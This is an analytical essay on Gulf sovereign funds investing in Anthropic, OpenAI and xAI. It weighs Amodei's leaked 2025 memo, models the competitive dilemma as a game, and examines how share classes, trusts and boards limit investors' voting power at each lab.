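The list of acceptable countries had changed less than Kurko (2025) suggested by calling this an about-face in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. Anthropic had already tolerated an Emirati state fund buying its shares from FTX in 2024, and it has not named a Saudi fund among the main investors in its rounds since. The larger change was that Anthropic would now approach the funds and spend their cash. A company can come to depend on an investor that pays it directly, which could not happen when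 the money went to FTX.

Amodei estimated that "easily $100B or more" was available in the Middle East and wrote that staying on the frontier would be substantially harder without it. Anthropic's founders have long argued that safety research requires the most capable models, and that a careful lab at the frontier can influence how other labs behave. The case for taking Gulf money therefore depends on both the claim that the money keeps Anthropic at the frontier and the claim that Anthropic's presence there makes AI safer. Someone who rejects the second claim has no reason to accept the conclusion, however scarce capital was.

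The $100 billion figure describes the region's supply of money, and Anthropic could have used only a fraction of it. In March 2025 the company raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, which was less than the whole pool. Selling even $10 billion of new shares at that valuation would have given the buyers 14% of Anthropic. Amodei gave a more useful estimate later in the message, guessing that Anthropic could get many billions without conceding anything beyond the shares. That would have equaled one or more rounds the size of the March one.

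Amodei accepted that the investment would enrich "dictators" and called this a real downside. But he concluded that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on.

Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds together manage more than $1.5 trillion, so MGX's $20 billion paper gain added little more than 1%. A government that rich can already pay for all the police and surveillance it wants, so the extra money probably changes little about what it can do to its critics. This is a reply to the objection about consequences, but not to people who think a company should not go into business with such a government at any price.

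**Soft power.** Amodei's more specific worry was about later funding rounds. He planned to offer only "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial" stakes, which would give investors no leverage by contract. But he thought an investor that might contribute to the next round would still have some leverage, because it could decline to invest again. He also feared that the largest sums might be unavailable without further concessions. He intended to raise what Anthropic could without those concessions and to refuse if investors asked for more.

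Amodei was right that the funds would keep coming back. Zawya reported that Qatar's fund joined three rounds in a row. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that buying across several rounds had kept MGX's average entry price attractive, Varghese reported. The soft power Amodei described depends on repeat investment, but repeat investment does not show that either fund has used that power.

The plan to hold firm is hard to reconcile with the first argument. If Anthropic could not easily stay at the frontier without Gulf capital, refusing an investor's request would have hurt the company, and the investor would have known it. The plan and the argument are consistent only if the need was temporary. A fund can't take back money it has already paid for shares, so a lab might accept the money while weak and be able to refuse requests once it had grown. This is roughly what happened at Anthropic,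 but Amodei could not have counted on it in July 2025.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. In the memo, he said he expected critics to quote this against him, and he labeled the problem a "Comms Headache". He thought the press looked for hypocrisy without understanding the substance.

He had a good reply to the literal charge, because a shareholder with no votes and no say can't set terms. But he conceded in the same message that Gulf investors would gain some soft power. To the extent that they did, they would have a small part in setting the terms, and the critics would have a point. The strength of the charge therefore depends on how much soft power the money buys, so the charge is more than a public relations problem.

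### Why shares and data centers are different

Amodei objected most strongly to placing AI hardware in the Middle East, because he thought it dangerous to hand authoritarian governments a key part of the AI supply chain. He distinguished Anthropic building there from Anthropic accepting investment. Tangermann, in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic Saying It’s…*, quotes him as calling commercial business in the region a "pure positive", provided that Anthropic built no data centers there and enforced its acceptable use rules.

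The distinction has a sound physical basis. A government can send soldiers to seize a data center on its own territory and may then be able to use any frontier model running there, whereas seizing shares gives it no computing power. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* also describes the danger that a government could expropriate large data centers and use the AI running inside them.

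The essay was milder than the message to staff. Amodei ranked undemocratic countries with large data centers well below China as a threat, since hosting a model does not enable a country to build a better one. In a footnote he acknowledged arguments for building in such countries, especially if companies from democracies control the sites, and wrote that the risk is small unless the data centers are very large. On balance he advised caution about those. A company following the essay could build a modest data center in Abu Dhabi, which the condition in the 2025 message would have ruled out.

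The distinction is less useful against pressure. A fund that wants a data center in its own country can raise the subject while discussing its next investment, and MGX invests in both labs and data centers. Selling Claude in the region creates another relationship that a government could threaten to end. The phrase "pure positive" also leaves out what a state customer might do with the model. Anthropic's usage rules are meant to address this risk, but they work only if the company can detect violations and is willing to lose the customer.

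### The race to the bottom as a game

Amodei blamed the situation partly on Washington. He argued that without a central authority to stop them, AI labs could pull ahead of their rivals by getting "deeper and deeper in bed" with Gulf governments. Anthropic had pushed for a collective limit but failed to get one, so it now had to deal with the problem on its own.

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a Biden administration rule, would have restricted how many advanced American chips most countries could import. Anthropic publicly supported it in April 2025. The following month President Trump rescinded it on the day he landed in Riyadh, according to Phenomenal World (2026), and the Saudis secured the right to import 18,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined the trip, but Kurko noted that Anthropic did not.

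A simple game shows what the complaint assumes. Labs A and B each decide whether to take Gulf money. If only one takes it, that lab gains 3 points of competitive advantage and its rival loses 3. If both take it or both refuse, neither gets ahead. A lab that takes the money also gets a 1-point penalty for enriching autocrats and exposing itself to pressure. The numbers are invented, and the result depends only on the advantage being larger than the penalty.

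| | B refuses | B takes the money |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: 2 |
| **A takes the money** | A: 2, B: −3 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B refuses, A gets 2 by taking the money and 0 by refusing. If B takes it, A gets −1 by taking it and −3 by refusing. A does better by taking the money either way, and so does B, so both end up with −1. If both had refused, each would have gotten 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it matches Amodei's description of a company that wishes it were not in this position.

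The result changes if other investors would replace the Gulf money at about the same price. The advantage of taking it might then be worth only half a point, less than the 1-point downside. Each lab would do best to refuse the money regardless of what the other did, so there would be no race. Amodei's complaint therefore holds only if Gulf capital is hard to replace.

The result also changes if the money helps labs in absolute terms, for instance by letting them build products that customers want. Suppose the money is worth 2 extra points to any lab that takes it. If both labs take it, each now gets 1, which is better than the 0 each gets if both refuse. Both labs prefer this outcome, and any harm falls on other people. The labs would therefore have no reason to agree on joint restraint, and only a government could impose it.

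A government could do that by putting a penalty of more than 2 points on taking the money in the original game. The diffusion framework imposed no such penalty, because it covered chips and would have left Mubadala and MGX free to buy shares in American labs. Amodei described a collective failure over data centers, saying that rivals were ready to place their largest training runs in the Gulf. He then used that failure to justify a different step, taking investment to win back some of the lost ground. The argument is coherent, but it means that Anthropic could have won its fight over chips and still faced the same offer of money.

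### When one lab's refusal matters

By July 2025 Anthropic faced the situation in the right-hand column of the table. OpenAI and xAI had both taken Gulf sovereign money in late 2024, so Anthropic could no longer prevent them from starting to take it by refusing it itself.

It might still have helped bring about a truce in later rounds. Suppose the two labs face the same choice every round, and each promises to refuse the money for as long as the other does. A lab that breaks the promise gains 2 points once and then loses 1 point in every later round, while keeping the promise earns 0 throughout. The promise holds only if each lab values the next round at least two-thirds as much as the current one. Labs that expect the decisive years of AI development to come very soon will value later rounds less than that. A truce among the labs that depend on outside investors would also have left all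 of them at a disadvantage against Google, which can pay for its models from its own profits.

The 1-point cost combines two harms, enriching dictators and exposing Anthropic to pressure, and refusing the money does more to prevent the second. If Anthropic turns MGX away, MGX can buy more of OpenAI or xAI, so the rulers lose only the difference between Anthropic's returns and those of the next-best purchase. The refused money may also strengthen a rival. But a fund with no stake in Anthropic and no prospect of one has little to withhold from it. A lab worried mainly about its own independence therefore has a much better reason to refuse alone than one worried mainly about enriching dictators.

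The FTX sale is an exception, at least in hindsight. Those shares rose about thirty-two-fold by Anthropic's first day of trading, and few other investments would have done as well, so rejecting Mubadala in 2024 would have kept more money from Abu Dhabi than any refusal since, at no direct cost to Anthropic. Nobody could have known the shares would rise so far, but the company had a veto and a reason to think about using it, since it was excluding Saudi Arabia from the same sale.

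Amodei has responded differently to another dilemma of this kind. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he discusses filters that stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. The filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and he worries that competitors could save money by removing theirs. Anthropic keeps its filters anyway, so a race to the bottom doesn't by itself settle whether the company should take Gulf money. A lab can afford a 5% expense, and Amodei's case for taking the money depends on the claim that refusing it would have hurt Anthropic far more than that.

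### Whether Anthropic needed the money

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing lets readers compare the Gulf contribution with the rest of the company's funding. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The three combinations of purchases that fit MGX's reported gain imply that it paid Anthropic between $1.9 billion and $5.4 billion before the listing. That leaves out the FTX shares, which brought Anthropic no cash. If Qatar's undisclosed contribution matched the highest estimate for MGX, the two funds together supplied $10.8 billion:

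| | Amount | Share of the $141bn raised |
|---|---|---|
| MGX, low estimate | $1.9bn | 1.3% |
| MGX, high estimate | $5.4bn | 3.8% |
| MGX high estimate, matched by Qatar | $10.8bn | 7.7% |

The two funds, which Al-Monitor's *Gulf gets in on Anthropic’s $81.3B IPO* (2026) describes as major backers, were prominent investors but on these estimates supplied a small part of the cash. Without any of the $10.8 billion, and with nobody else replacing it, Anthropic would still have had about $120 billion when it filed.

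Other investors probably would have made up the difference. Zawya lists ten firms that led or co-led the $65 billion round in May 2026, and none was from the Gulf. The November listing is even clearer evidence of demand. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but sold 980 million at $83, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan. The extra 155 million shares brought in $12.9 billion, more than the highest of the three estimates.

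Anthropic had reason to hold a great deal of capital, though not necessarily from the Gulf. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and its cash on hand covered only about a sixth of that. Even unspent money can be useful, because suppliers sign contracts of that size more readily with a customer that has a large bank balance. But it seems unlikely that a supplier content with a customer holding $131 billion would have walked away from one holding $120 billion. Anthropic also brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

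Amodei had none of these figures in July 2025, when nobody could have relied on a trillion-dollar valuation within sixteen months. He could see that OpenAI was partway through a $40 billion round, more than eleven times the size of Anthropic's latest. In the week of the leak, Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* noted reports that xAI was raising another $12 billion. Given those numbers, he could reasonably have feared that Anthropic would fall too far behind to recover.

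Even then, there were signs that American investors had plenty of money for AI labs. Transformer also relayed a report that Founders Fund and Dragoneer, both American, had each committed more than $1 billion to OpenAI's round. Dragoneer later helped lead a round for Anthropic. In September 2025, less than two months after the message, Anthropic closed a $13 billion round. The American firm ICONIQ led it with Fidelity and Lightspeed, and Qatar was one of many investors. If Qatar's share was $1 billion and Anthropic had turned it down without replacing it, the round would still have raised $12 billion.

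Gulf capital is easier to defend as insurance than as a necessity. In July 2025 Anthropic did not know whether American investors would keep funding increasingly expensive models, and willing investors in Abu Dhabi and Doha offered protection if the Americans stopped. That protection could be worth having even if Anthropic never needed it, but its value fell with each round that other investors filled. By February 2026 Anthropic could raise $30 billion, of which MGX probably supplied between 1% and 5%, and by November its listing was heavily oversubscribed. Amodei's argument best fits the autumn of 2025, but Anthropic first took money directly from MGX in 2026, when it needed that money less.

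### What critics and defenders can fairly argue

The best case against Anthropic is that its decision undermines trust in its other promises, even if Gulf investors never influence anything. Biddle, whose main charge is a double standard on authoritarianism, accepts that Abu Dhabi's stake is probably small and its influence limited. But Anthropic asks governments and the public to trust limits that it sets for itself, including limits on how it develops dangerous models. Amodei's message shows that the company gave up one limit because competitors had ignored it, and that the replacement relied on the same executives to hold firm next time. If Anthropic gave up this limit over a capital shortage that never happened, it could give up a more important one in a real emergency.

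Defenders can answer that Anthropic gave up only the least valuable part of its position. A passive shareholding gives a foreign government far less power than a data center does, and Amodei still objected to Gulf data centers. Defenders can add that Gulf funds were going to own a large part of the AI industry anyway. If Anthropic alone had refused their money, it would have lost ground to rivals that, unlike Anthropic, were not campaigning for tighter chip export controls. Amodei also told employees about the downsides before taking the money, rather than presenting only the benefits.

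That defense is right to distinguish shares from hardware, and nothing about Anthropic's later finances undermines the distinction. Its claim that refusing the money would have weakened Anthropic looks weak now that the sums are known. The money was a few percent of Anthropic's capital, most of it replaceable, and going without it would hardly have changed the company's standing against OpenAI. The critics are more convincing on whether Anthropic needed the money, at least for the 2026 purchases, but they have not shown that taking it did much harm.

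### What OpenAI and xAI have said

OpenAI has made a similar public argument about democracy, so the charge of inconsistency applies to it too. In July 2024, Altman wrote in The Washington Post that the world faced a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI shaped by authoritarian governments. MGX joined OpenAI's funding round less than three months later.

Altman has presented work with Gulf governments mainly as a way to spread American technology. In May 2025 OpenAI launched a program to help countries build AI infrastructure on what it called democratic principles, and its first project was Stargate UAE, a data center in Abu Dhabi. Altman's reasoning is almost the reverse of Amodei's, since he sees hardware in the region as a benefit to democracies. His argument is also more about data centers than shareholders. OpenAI has not published a comparable discussion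 of whether Gulf investors might gain soft power over the company.

Musk raised the issue himself in April 2022. After Prince Alwaleed publicly rejected his offer for Twitter, Musk asked him how much of the company the Saudi kingdom owned and what the kingdom's views were on journalists' freedom of speech. Within a month, Alwaleed had agreed to keep his Twitter shares, which later gave him a stake in xAI. When xAI raised money directly from Gulf funds, its announcements listed them among the investors without discussing the politics.

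Anthropic's announcements did the same for Qatar and MGX, and the company declined to comment when Biddle asked about Abu Dhabi's stake. Its reasoning is public only because someone leaked the 2025 memo. Altman and Musk may have weighed the same drawbacks in private, so their silence is poor evidence that they cared less.

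## Votes and board seats: who controls each lab

Amodei told his staff that Gulf investors would get "purely financial" stakes, with no leverage in their terms. Outsiders can check part of this, because company charters and stock market filings show who elects the directors and how many votes each share carries.

Working out who controls a lab starts with the board, because directors hire and fire the chief executive and must propose most big changes, such as a merger, before shareholders can vote on them. The next step is to count the votes attached to each class of shares and find the decisions that need more than a simple majority, or a separate vote by one class.

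A small investor can swing a vote only if the other voters split by a margin smaller than its own share of the votes. To block a decision alone, an investor needs half the votes under a majority rule, or just over 15% if approval requires 85%. A fund with 2% of the votes could block a decision alone only if approval required more than 98%.

The examples below assume a fund owns 2% of a lab's existing shares. That is close to MGX's probable stake in Anthropic and may be more than its stake in OpenAI.

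### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October filing for its stock market listing, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, investors and the public | One per share, adding up to 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
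| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no stock in the company directly, fills four of them. Holders of Class F and Class A shares together elect the other three, which in practice means the founders do. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, as two of those three directors.

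A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, so four people can settle almost any question that goes to shareholders. Issuing new shares doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep the same say, and reported that each owns about 240 million Class A shares. The reported gain of MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, implies that it has between 235 million and 277 million shares. MGX therefore probably owns about as much of Anthropic as Amodei, the chief executive and one of the seven founders, but it has no say in how the Class F vote is cast.

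The trust is the only other body with comparable power. Four of its five seats were filled in late October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors have no formal role in choosing them.

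The trust's majority depends on filling all four of its board seats, though. One fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's analysis of the charter then in force. That left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders. The charter let the chief executive break a tie, so during those months Amodei and two colleagues could have outvoted the trust's directors.

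### What 2% of Anthropic can decide

The example fund owns 265 million of Anthropic's 13.25 billion or so existing shares. At most about 9.5 billion of those are Class A, so the fund has 2.8% of Class A. Since Class A as a whole gets 49.9% of the general vote, the fund's part is 2.8% of 49.9%, or about 1.4%. (It would be 1.5% if the 13.25 billion also includes the 847 million non-voting shares that Anthropic put into its own charitable fund.)

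That 1.4% cannot change the outcome of a vote while the founders agree. Even if every other Class A holder voted against them, the founders would win 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warns buyers in its filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any shareholder vote.

Three Gulf funds with 2% each would together have 8.4% of Class A and 4.2% of the general vote, which is still not enough to change any result. Each fund could stay anonymous on its own, but if they agreed to vote together they would have to disclose the agreement, because the American rule on disclosing holdings above 5% treats shareholders who agree to act together as a single holder.

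The founders' control of the general vote has two exceptions. The first applies when the founders can't reach a majority among themselves. With seven founders and a yes-or-no question, this can happen only if a founder abstains or has left. Their company then has to cast the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders cast theirs. The fund's 2.8% of Class A would count in full, and it could decide the matter if the other holders were almost evenly split.

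The other exception is a class vote. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, usually gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter change that would worsen that class's rights. The founders' special share doesn't count in that vote, but the founders own about 18% of Class A. Three Gulf funds with 8.4% would need support from holders of another 41.6% to block such a change.

MGX may have fewer votes than the example fund. CNBC reported in 2024 that the Anthropic shares FTX was selling carried no voting rights, and shares from that sale probably make up most of MGX's holding. If they converted to Class A shares at the listing, MGX has between 1.2% and 1.5% of the general vote. If they are still non-voting, MGX can vote only the shares it bought in 2026, which would give it about 0.4% to 0.6% of the general vote.

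### When the founders leave, and who can change the trust

The founders' control has no set end date, but it can end if enough of them leave the company that holds the Class F share. A founder leaves that company by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, Ya Libnan reported. The share goes away once the company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

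Class A would then hold the entire general vote, and the example fund's portion would double from 1.4% to 2.8%. Class A would still elect only a minority of the board, because the trust's power to elect the majority doesn't expire. At that point Anthropic would also divide its directors into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), another Reuters report. Companies adopted such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, since a buyer has to win elections in more than one year to replace every director. A coalition of foreign funds would face the same obstacle.

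A patient investor might therefore care more about changing the trust than about winning elections. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter it without the trustees' consent. In June, before the listing, Fortune (2026) called this power a "kill switch". But loops found no such mechanism in the pre-listing charter, which let the trust's special stock convert into ordinary shares only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes agreed. From this, loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

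Suppose, for illustration, that agreement required 85% of the votes. Three Gulf funds with 6% between them could not have forced a change, and would have needed allies with more than another 9% to block one. Their votes would have mattered somewhat more than in an ordinary vote, because a change would have needed nearly everyone's support.

The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders can do so if the employees join them. The employees would probably take part through their Class E stock, which lets them vote on certain limited matters. If he is right, outside investors no longer supply the decisive votes for changing the trust, and a Gulf fund that wanted to weaken it would have to persuade Anthropic's founders and staff. The trust would then be better protected from outside investors than it was in June, but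 more exposed to the executives it supervises.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025, it moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation also appoints and removes every director of the business (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

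Holders of ordinary stock in OpenAI cannot vote on who sits on its board, however much they own. In that respect MGX has less formal power there than at Anthropic, where it can vote on three of the seven board seats, although other shareholders can outvote it.

Other votes could be closer. Delaware law requires shareholders to approve a merger, a sale of nearly all the company's assets, a dissolution and most changes to the charter. Suppose each OpenAI share carries one vote and a merger needs a majority of all shares. If the Foundation votes yes with its 26%, the merger needs slightly more than 24% from everyone else. A fund with 2% would be decisive if the other holders' yes votes came to between 22% and 24%. Three such funds voting together would be decisive if those votes came to between 18% and 24%, which is much more likely.

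So a Gulf bloc could matter more in a contested merger at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because no single holder has a majority of OpenAI's ordinary shares. But the bloc could only help approve or reject a merger the board had proposed, and the Foundation chooses the board. The calculation also leaves out any extra votes or vetoes that OpenAI may have written into its charter or promised to particular investors.

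Under Delaware law, shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose only if they hold at least 2% of its shares, alone or together. In a listed one, stock worth $2 million is enough. A 2% holder of OpenAI could bring a case that most of its investors could not bring alone. At Anthropic, MGX has the same right as thousands of other people. The right is weak in either company, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it.

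Investors have even less say over safety decisions. The California agreement gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Ordinarily, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so an investor who wanted to hurry a release would do better to talk to Altman than to gather votes.

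OpenAI's history is a good reason not to rely on a charter alone to judge who controls a lab. In November 2023 its board used its undisputed power to fire Altman. Four days later he was back, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on the board, but it had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, which mattered more. The episode shows that investors with something the company needs can help reverse a decision they had no right to vote on. MGX did not exist yet, however, and a holder of 1% or 2% could not do what Microsoft did.

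No Gulf fund is known to have a director at OpenAI. One director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, does have business with MGX. He joined the board in January 2025 and runs the BlackRock infrastructure firm that set up the AI Infrastructure Partnership with MGX and Microsoft. He owes his legal duty to OpenAI and does not represent MGX, so the connection may create goodwill but does not give MGX a vote.

### xAI before and after SpaceX

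Elon Musk controlled xAI both before and after the merger. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) combined the past accounts of SpaceX, xAI and the social network X as "entities under common control", the accounting term for companies with the same controlling owner. Kingdom Holding, MGX and the Qatari and Omani funds were therefore minority investors from the start. xAI had also dropped its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024, so its directors had no public purpose to weigh.

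SpaceX has two classes of stock. Class A, which the public bought, carries one vote per share, and Class B carries ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board by themselves, and both classes elect the rest together. According to investingLive (2026), Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B when the company filed in May 2026, which gave him 85.1% of the votes.

Those three percentages imply about 86 Class B shares for every 100 Class A shares, or 186 shares with roughly 957 votes in total. A fund with 2% of those shares has 3.7 of them. If they are all Class A, it has 3.7 votes, or 0.4% of the total. Three such funds together have 1.2%.

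The June listing added new Class A shares and would have lowered Musk's voting power only slightly, to about 84%. The Saudi company Humain, whose $3 billion investment became a stake of about 0.25% in SpaceX, has roughly 0.05% of the votes.

Only Class B shareholders can vote to remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director of SpaceX. According to Fortune (2026), a group of fund overseers complained in a letter that, "as a mathematical matter", he can lose those posts only by voting against himself. IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* lists several venture capitalists and a Google executive, Donald Harrison, among the other directors, but nobody from a Gulf fund. Google has been a large shareholder in SpaceX since 2015, and Harrison's seat suggests that a minority investor can get a place on Musk's board, though without majority control.

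| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation | Musk, through Class B |
| Who has a majority of general votes | Seven co-founders | Nobody, if each share has one vote | Musk |
| General votes of a fund with 2% of shares | 1.4% | 2%, on the same assumption | 0.4% |
| General votes of three such funds | 4.2% | 6% | 1.2% |

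### Vetoes that investors negotiate

A large private investor can get veto rights as well as charter votes. Investors in funding rounds usually buy preferred stock, which is paid before ordinary shares if the company fails or is sold. Protective provisions typically let preferred stockholders veto a sale of the company, new stock that ranks above theirs, charter changes that hurt them, and borrowing above a set limit.

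Investors who share a veto normally exercise it by majority vote, so a small investor can't use it alone. MGX supplied perhaps 1% to 5% of Anthropic's February 2026 round. Even if the investors in that round had their own veto, MGX would have needed many others to vote with it.

An investor can also get a veto by buying most of an older, smaller round. FTX supplied $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in 2022, and the Mubadala company ATIC later bought about 37% of FTX's shares. If everyone in that round paid the same price, ATIC ended up with about a third of it. If the shares had carried votes, ATIC would have had a strong position in any separate vote by that round's investors. But Anthropic had sold FTX non-voting stock, which also kept later buyers of FTX's shares out of such votes. This may have protected Anthropic more than its later choice between Saudi and Emirati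 buyers.

Under Anthropic's charter before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock elected one of the seven directors, whom loops identified as Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. Earlier versions of the charter required approval from either that director or 61% of the board, meaning five votes, for certain actions named in a confidential agreement. The investors' director could therefore block such an action unless five colleagues overruled her. By September 2026 the charter had replaced this with a narrower right, which protected the investors against dilution if she did not approve certain share issues, such as a new employee stock plan.

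Gulf funds with voting preferred stock would have had a small part in electing that director. None could have chosen her alone.

Most of these rights, including the vetoes and the investors' board seat, end when a company goes public because its preferred stock converts into common stock. Investors often keep registration rights, which oblige the company to help them sell their shares to the public. At Anthropic, the board seat that preferred investors used to fill is now filled by the general vote, which the founders control.

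A listed company can create new special rights after going public. Cooley's *Description of capital stock*, a law firm's model text for prospectuses, includes "undesignated" preferred shares, which a board can give vetoes or extra votes and sell to one investor without first asking the other shareholders. A listed lab short of cash could use these shares to offer a sovereign fund more than a passive stake, but unlike a private company, it would have to disclose the terms.

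The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its shareholders to approve the founders' new voting control. This was existing investors' last chance to object before Anthropic listed. MGX and Qatar's fund were shareholders by then, but neither has disclosed whether or how it voted. Both had a financial reason to agree, since a listing would let them sell their shares at a known price.

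### Which Gulf terms are public

The votes attached to each class of stock and the names of the directors are public at Anthropic and SpaceX. They show that no Gulf fund controls either company or elects a director by itself. At OpenAI, the Foundation's power over the board is public, but the company has not published its agreements with MGX for any of their transactions.

Almost none of the privately negotiated terms are public. In early October 2026 Anthropic had not published its investors' rights agreement, voting agreement or trust agreement. The voting agreement matters because the trust is a party to it and, as loops pointed out, it could bind the trust in choosing directors. According to loops, the listing might make some of these documents public. Companies that list usually file agreements with their investors as a group, but a side letter (a separate contract that gives one investor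 an extra right) can stay private if the company judges it immaterial.

Amodei's phrase "purely financial" therefore describes what he intended to offer. Anthropic's share classes and its lack of any Gulf director are consistent with that, but they don't rule out a side letter granting, say, an observer's seat until the listing. Such a right could still be in force at OpenAI because it is still private.

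### What MGX got at TikTok

TikTok's American business shows what MGX obtains when governance is part of the deal. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to give up control of the business or face a ban. ByteDance agreed to put the business into a joint venture with three managing investors: MGX, the software company Oracle and the private equity firm Silver Lake. Each has a 15% stake, according to a staff memo reported by Fortune (2025). ByteDance kept 19.9%, affiliates of its existing investors have 30.1%, and other new investors have 5%.

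The TikTok deal closed in January 2026. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) named all seven directors, including David Scott, MGX's chief strategy and safety officer. Oracle and Silver Lake also have one seat each. The venture's announcement, which Silver Lake published, also lists Scott as a member of the board's security committee.

| | TikTok's US venture | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
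| MGX's share of the company | 15% | About 2% (estimate) |
| Value of that share | About $2.1 billion | $23–27 billion (estimate) |
| Directors from MGX | One of seven | None |
| Committee seats | Security committee | None |

The size of a fund's investment in a company is a poor guide to its formal power there. MGX's Anthropic stake is worth more than ten times as much as its TikTok stake but comes with no board seat. The TikTok figure is 15% of the roughly $14 billion that Axios reported for the whole business.

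Scott is one of seven directors, so he needs three others to agree with him to carry a vote, and most of the directors are American. Silver Lake's director might often be one of the three, since Silver Lake owns part of MGX's sister company G42, but he has his own investors to answer to. Scott's seat guarantees him a place in the discussion before the board decides, including on the committee that handles security. No Gulf fund is known to have a place in such discussions at any of the three labs.

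The comparison is limited because ByteDance had to give up control, so whoever bought in was going to get board seats. Anthropic and OpenAI were selling shares to investors who competed to buy them, and could keep control. MGX's seat at TikTok shows that the fund is not passive by policy, but not that it asked the labs for a seat and was refused. MGX has an executive ready to sit on a technology company's board, and the American government accepted him at TikTok, which is relevant to how much federal review protects the labs.

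### Power without accountability

These structures prevent almost anyone, including Gulf funds, from gaining control of a lab through votes. Critics object that this leaves power with a few founders and trustees who are accountable to nobody. The fund overseers who wrote to SpaceX raised this objection on behalf of investors, complaining that shareholders carry most of the risk but cannot remove the man who runs the company. The lack of accountability is a more serious problem for the public, because it affects who can stop a lab from releasing something dangerous.

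Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's trust is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped pick the first trustees. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. A Wall Street Journal report, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), called the trust opaque. Nasdaq normally expects the committee that nominates directors to be independent, but Anthropic uses an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei on it.

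Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to supervise, which raises doubts about their oversight. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," though she thinks the 2025 agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals did.

Defenders reply that answering to shareholders isn't answering to the public. Under one share, one vote, Anthropic's richest investors, MGX among them, would have the most say over the company, and a bidder with enough money could buy the rest of the votes. Trustees who own no stock can at least turn down a profitable but dangerous product without losing money themselves. Lichtenberg cites a finding by the finance professor Jay Ritter that technology companies that went public with several share classes have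 beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. That may reassure investors, but a rising share price isn't evidence that a lab is safe or independent of a foreign government.

The defenders are right that all three structures guard against Abu Dhabi or Riyadh outvoting a lab's leadership, and SpaceX's does so most completely. But the critics are right that where four founders or one man can decide nearly everything, a government that wants something from the lab knows whom to court. If those people choose to oblige it, the other shareholders can't overrule them. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation could step in by replacing directors. SpaceX has no equivalent, so winning over one person there would be enough.

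## What investors can see and what their governments can obtain

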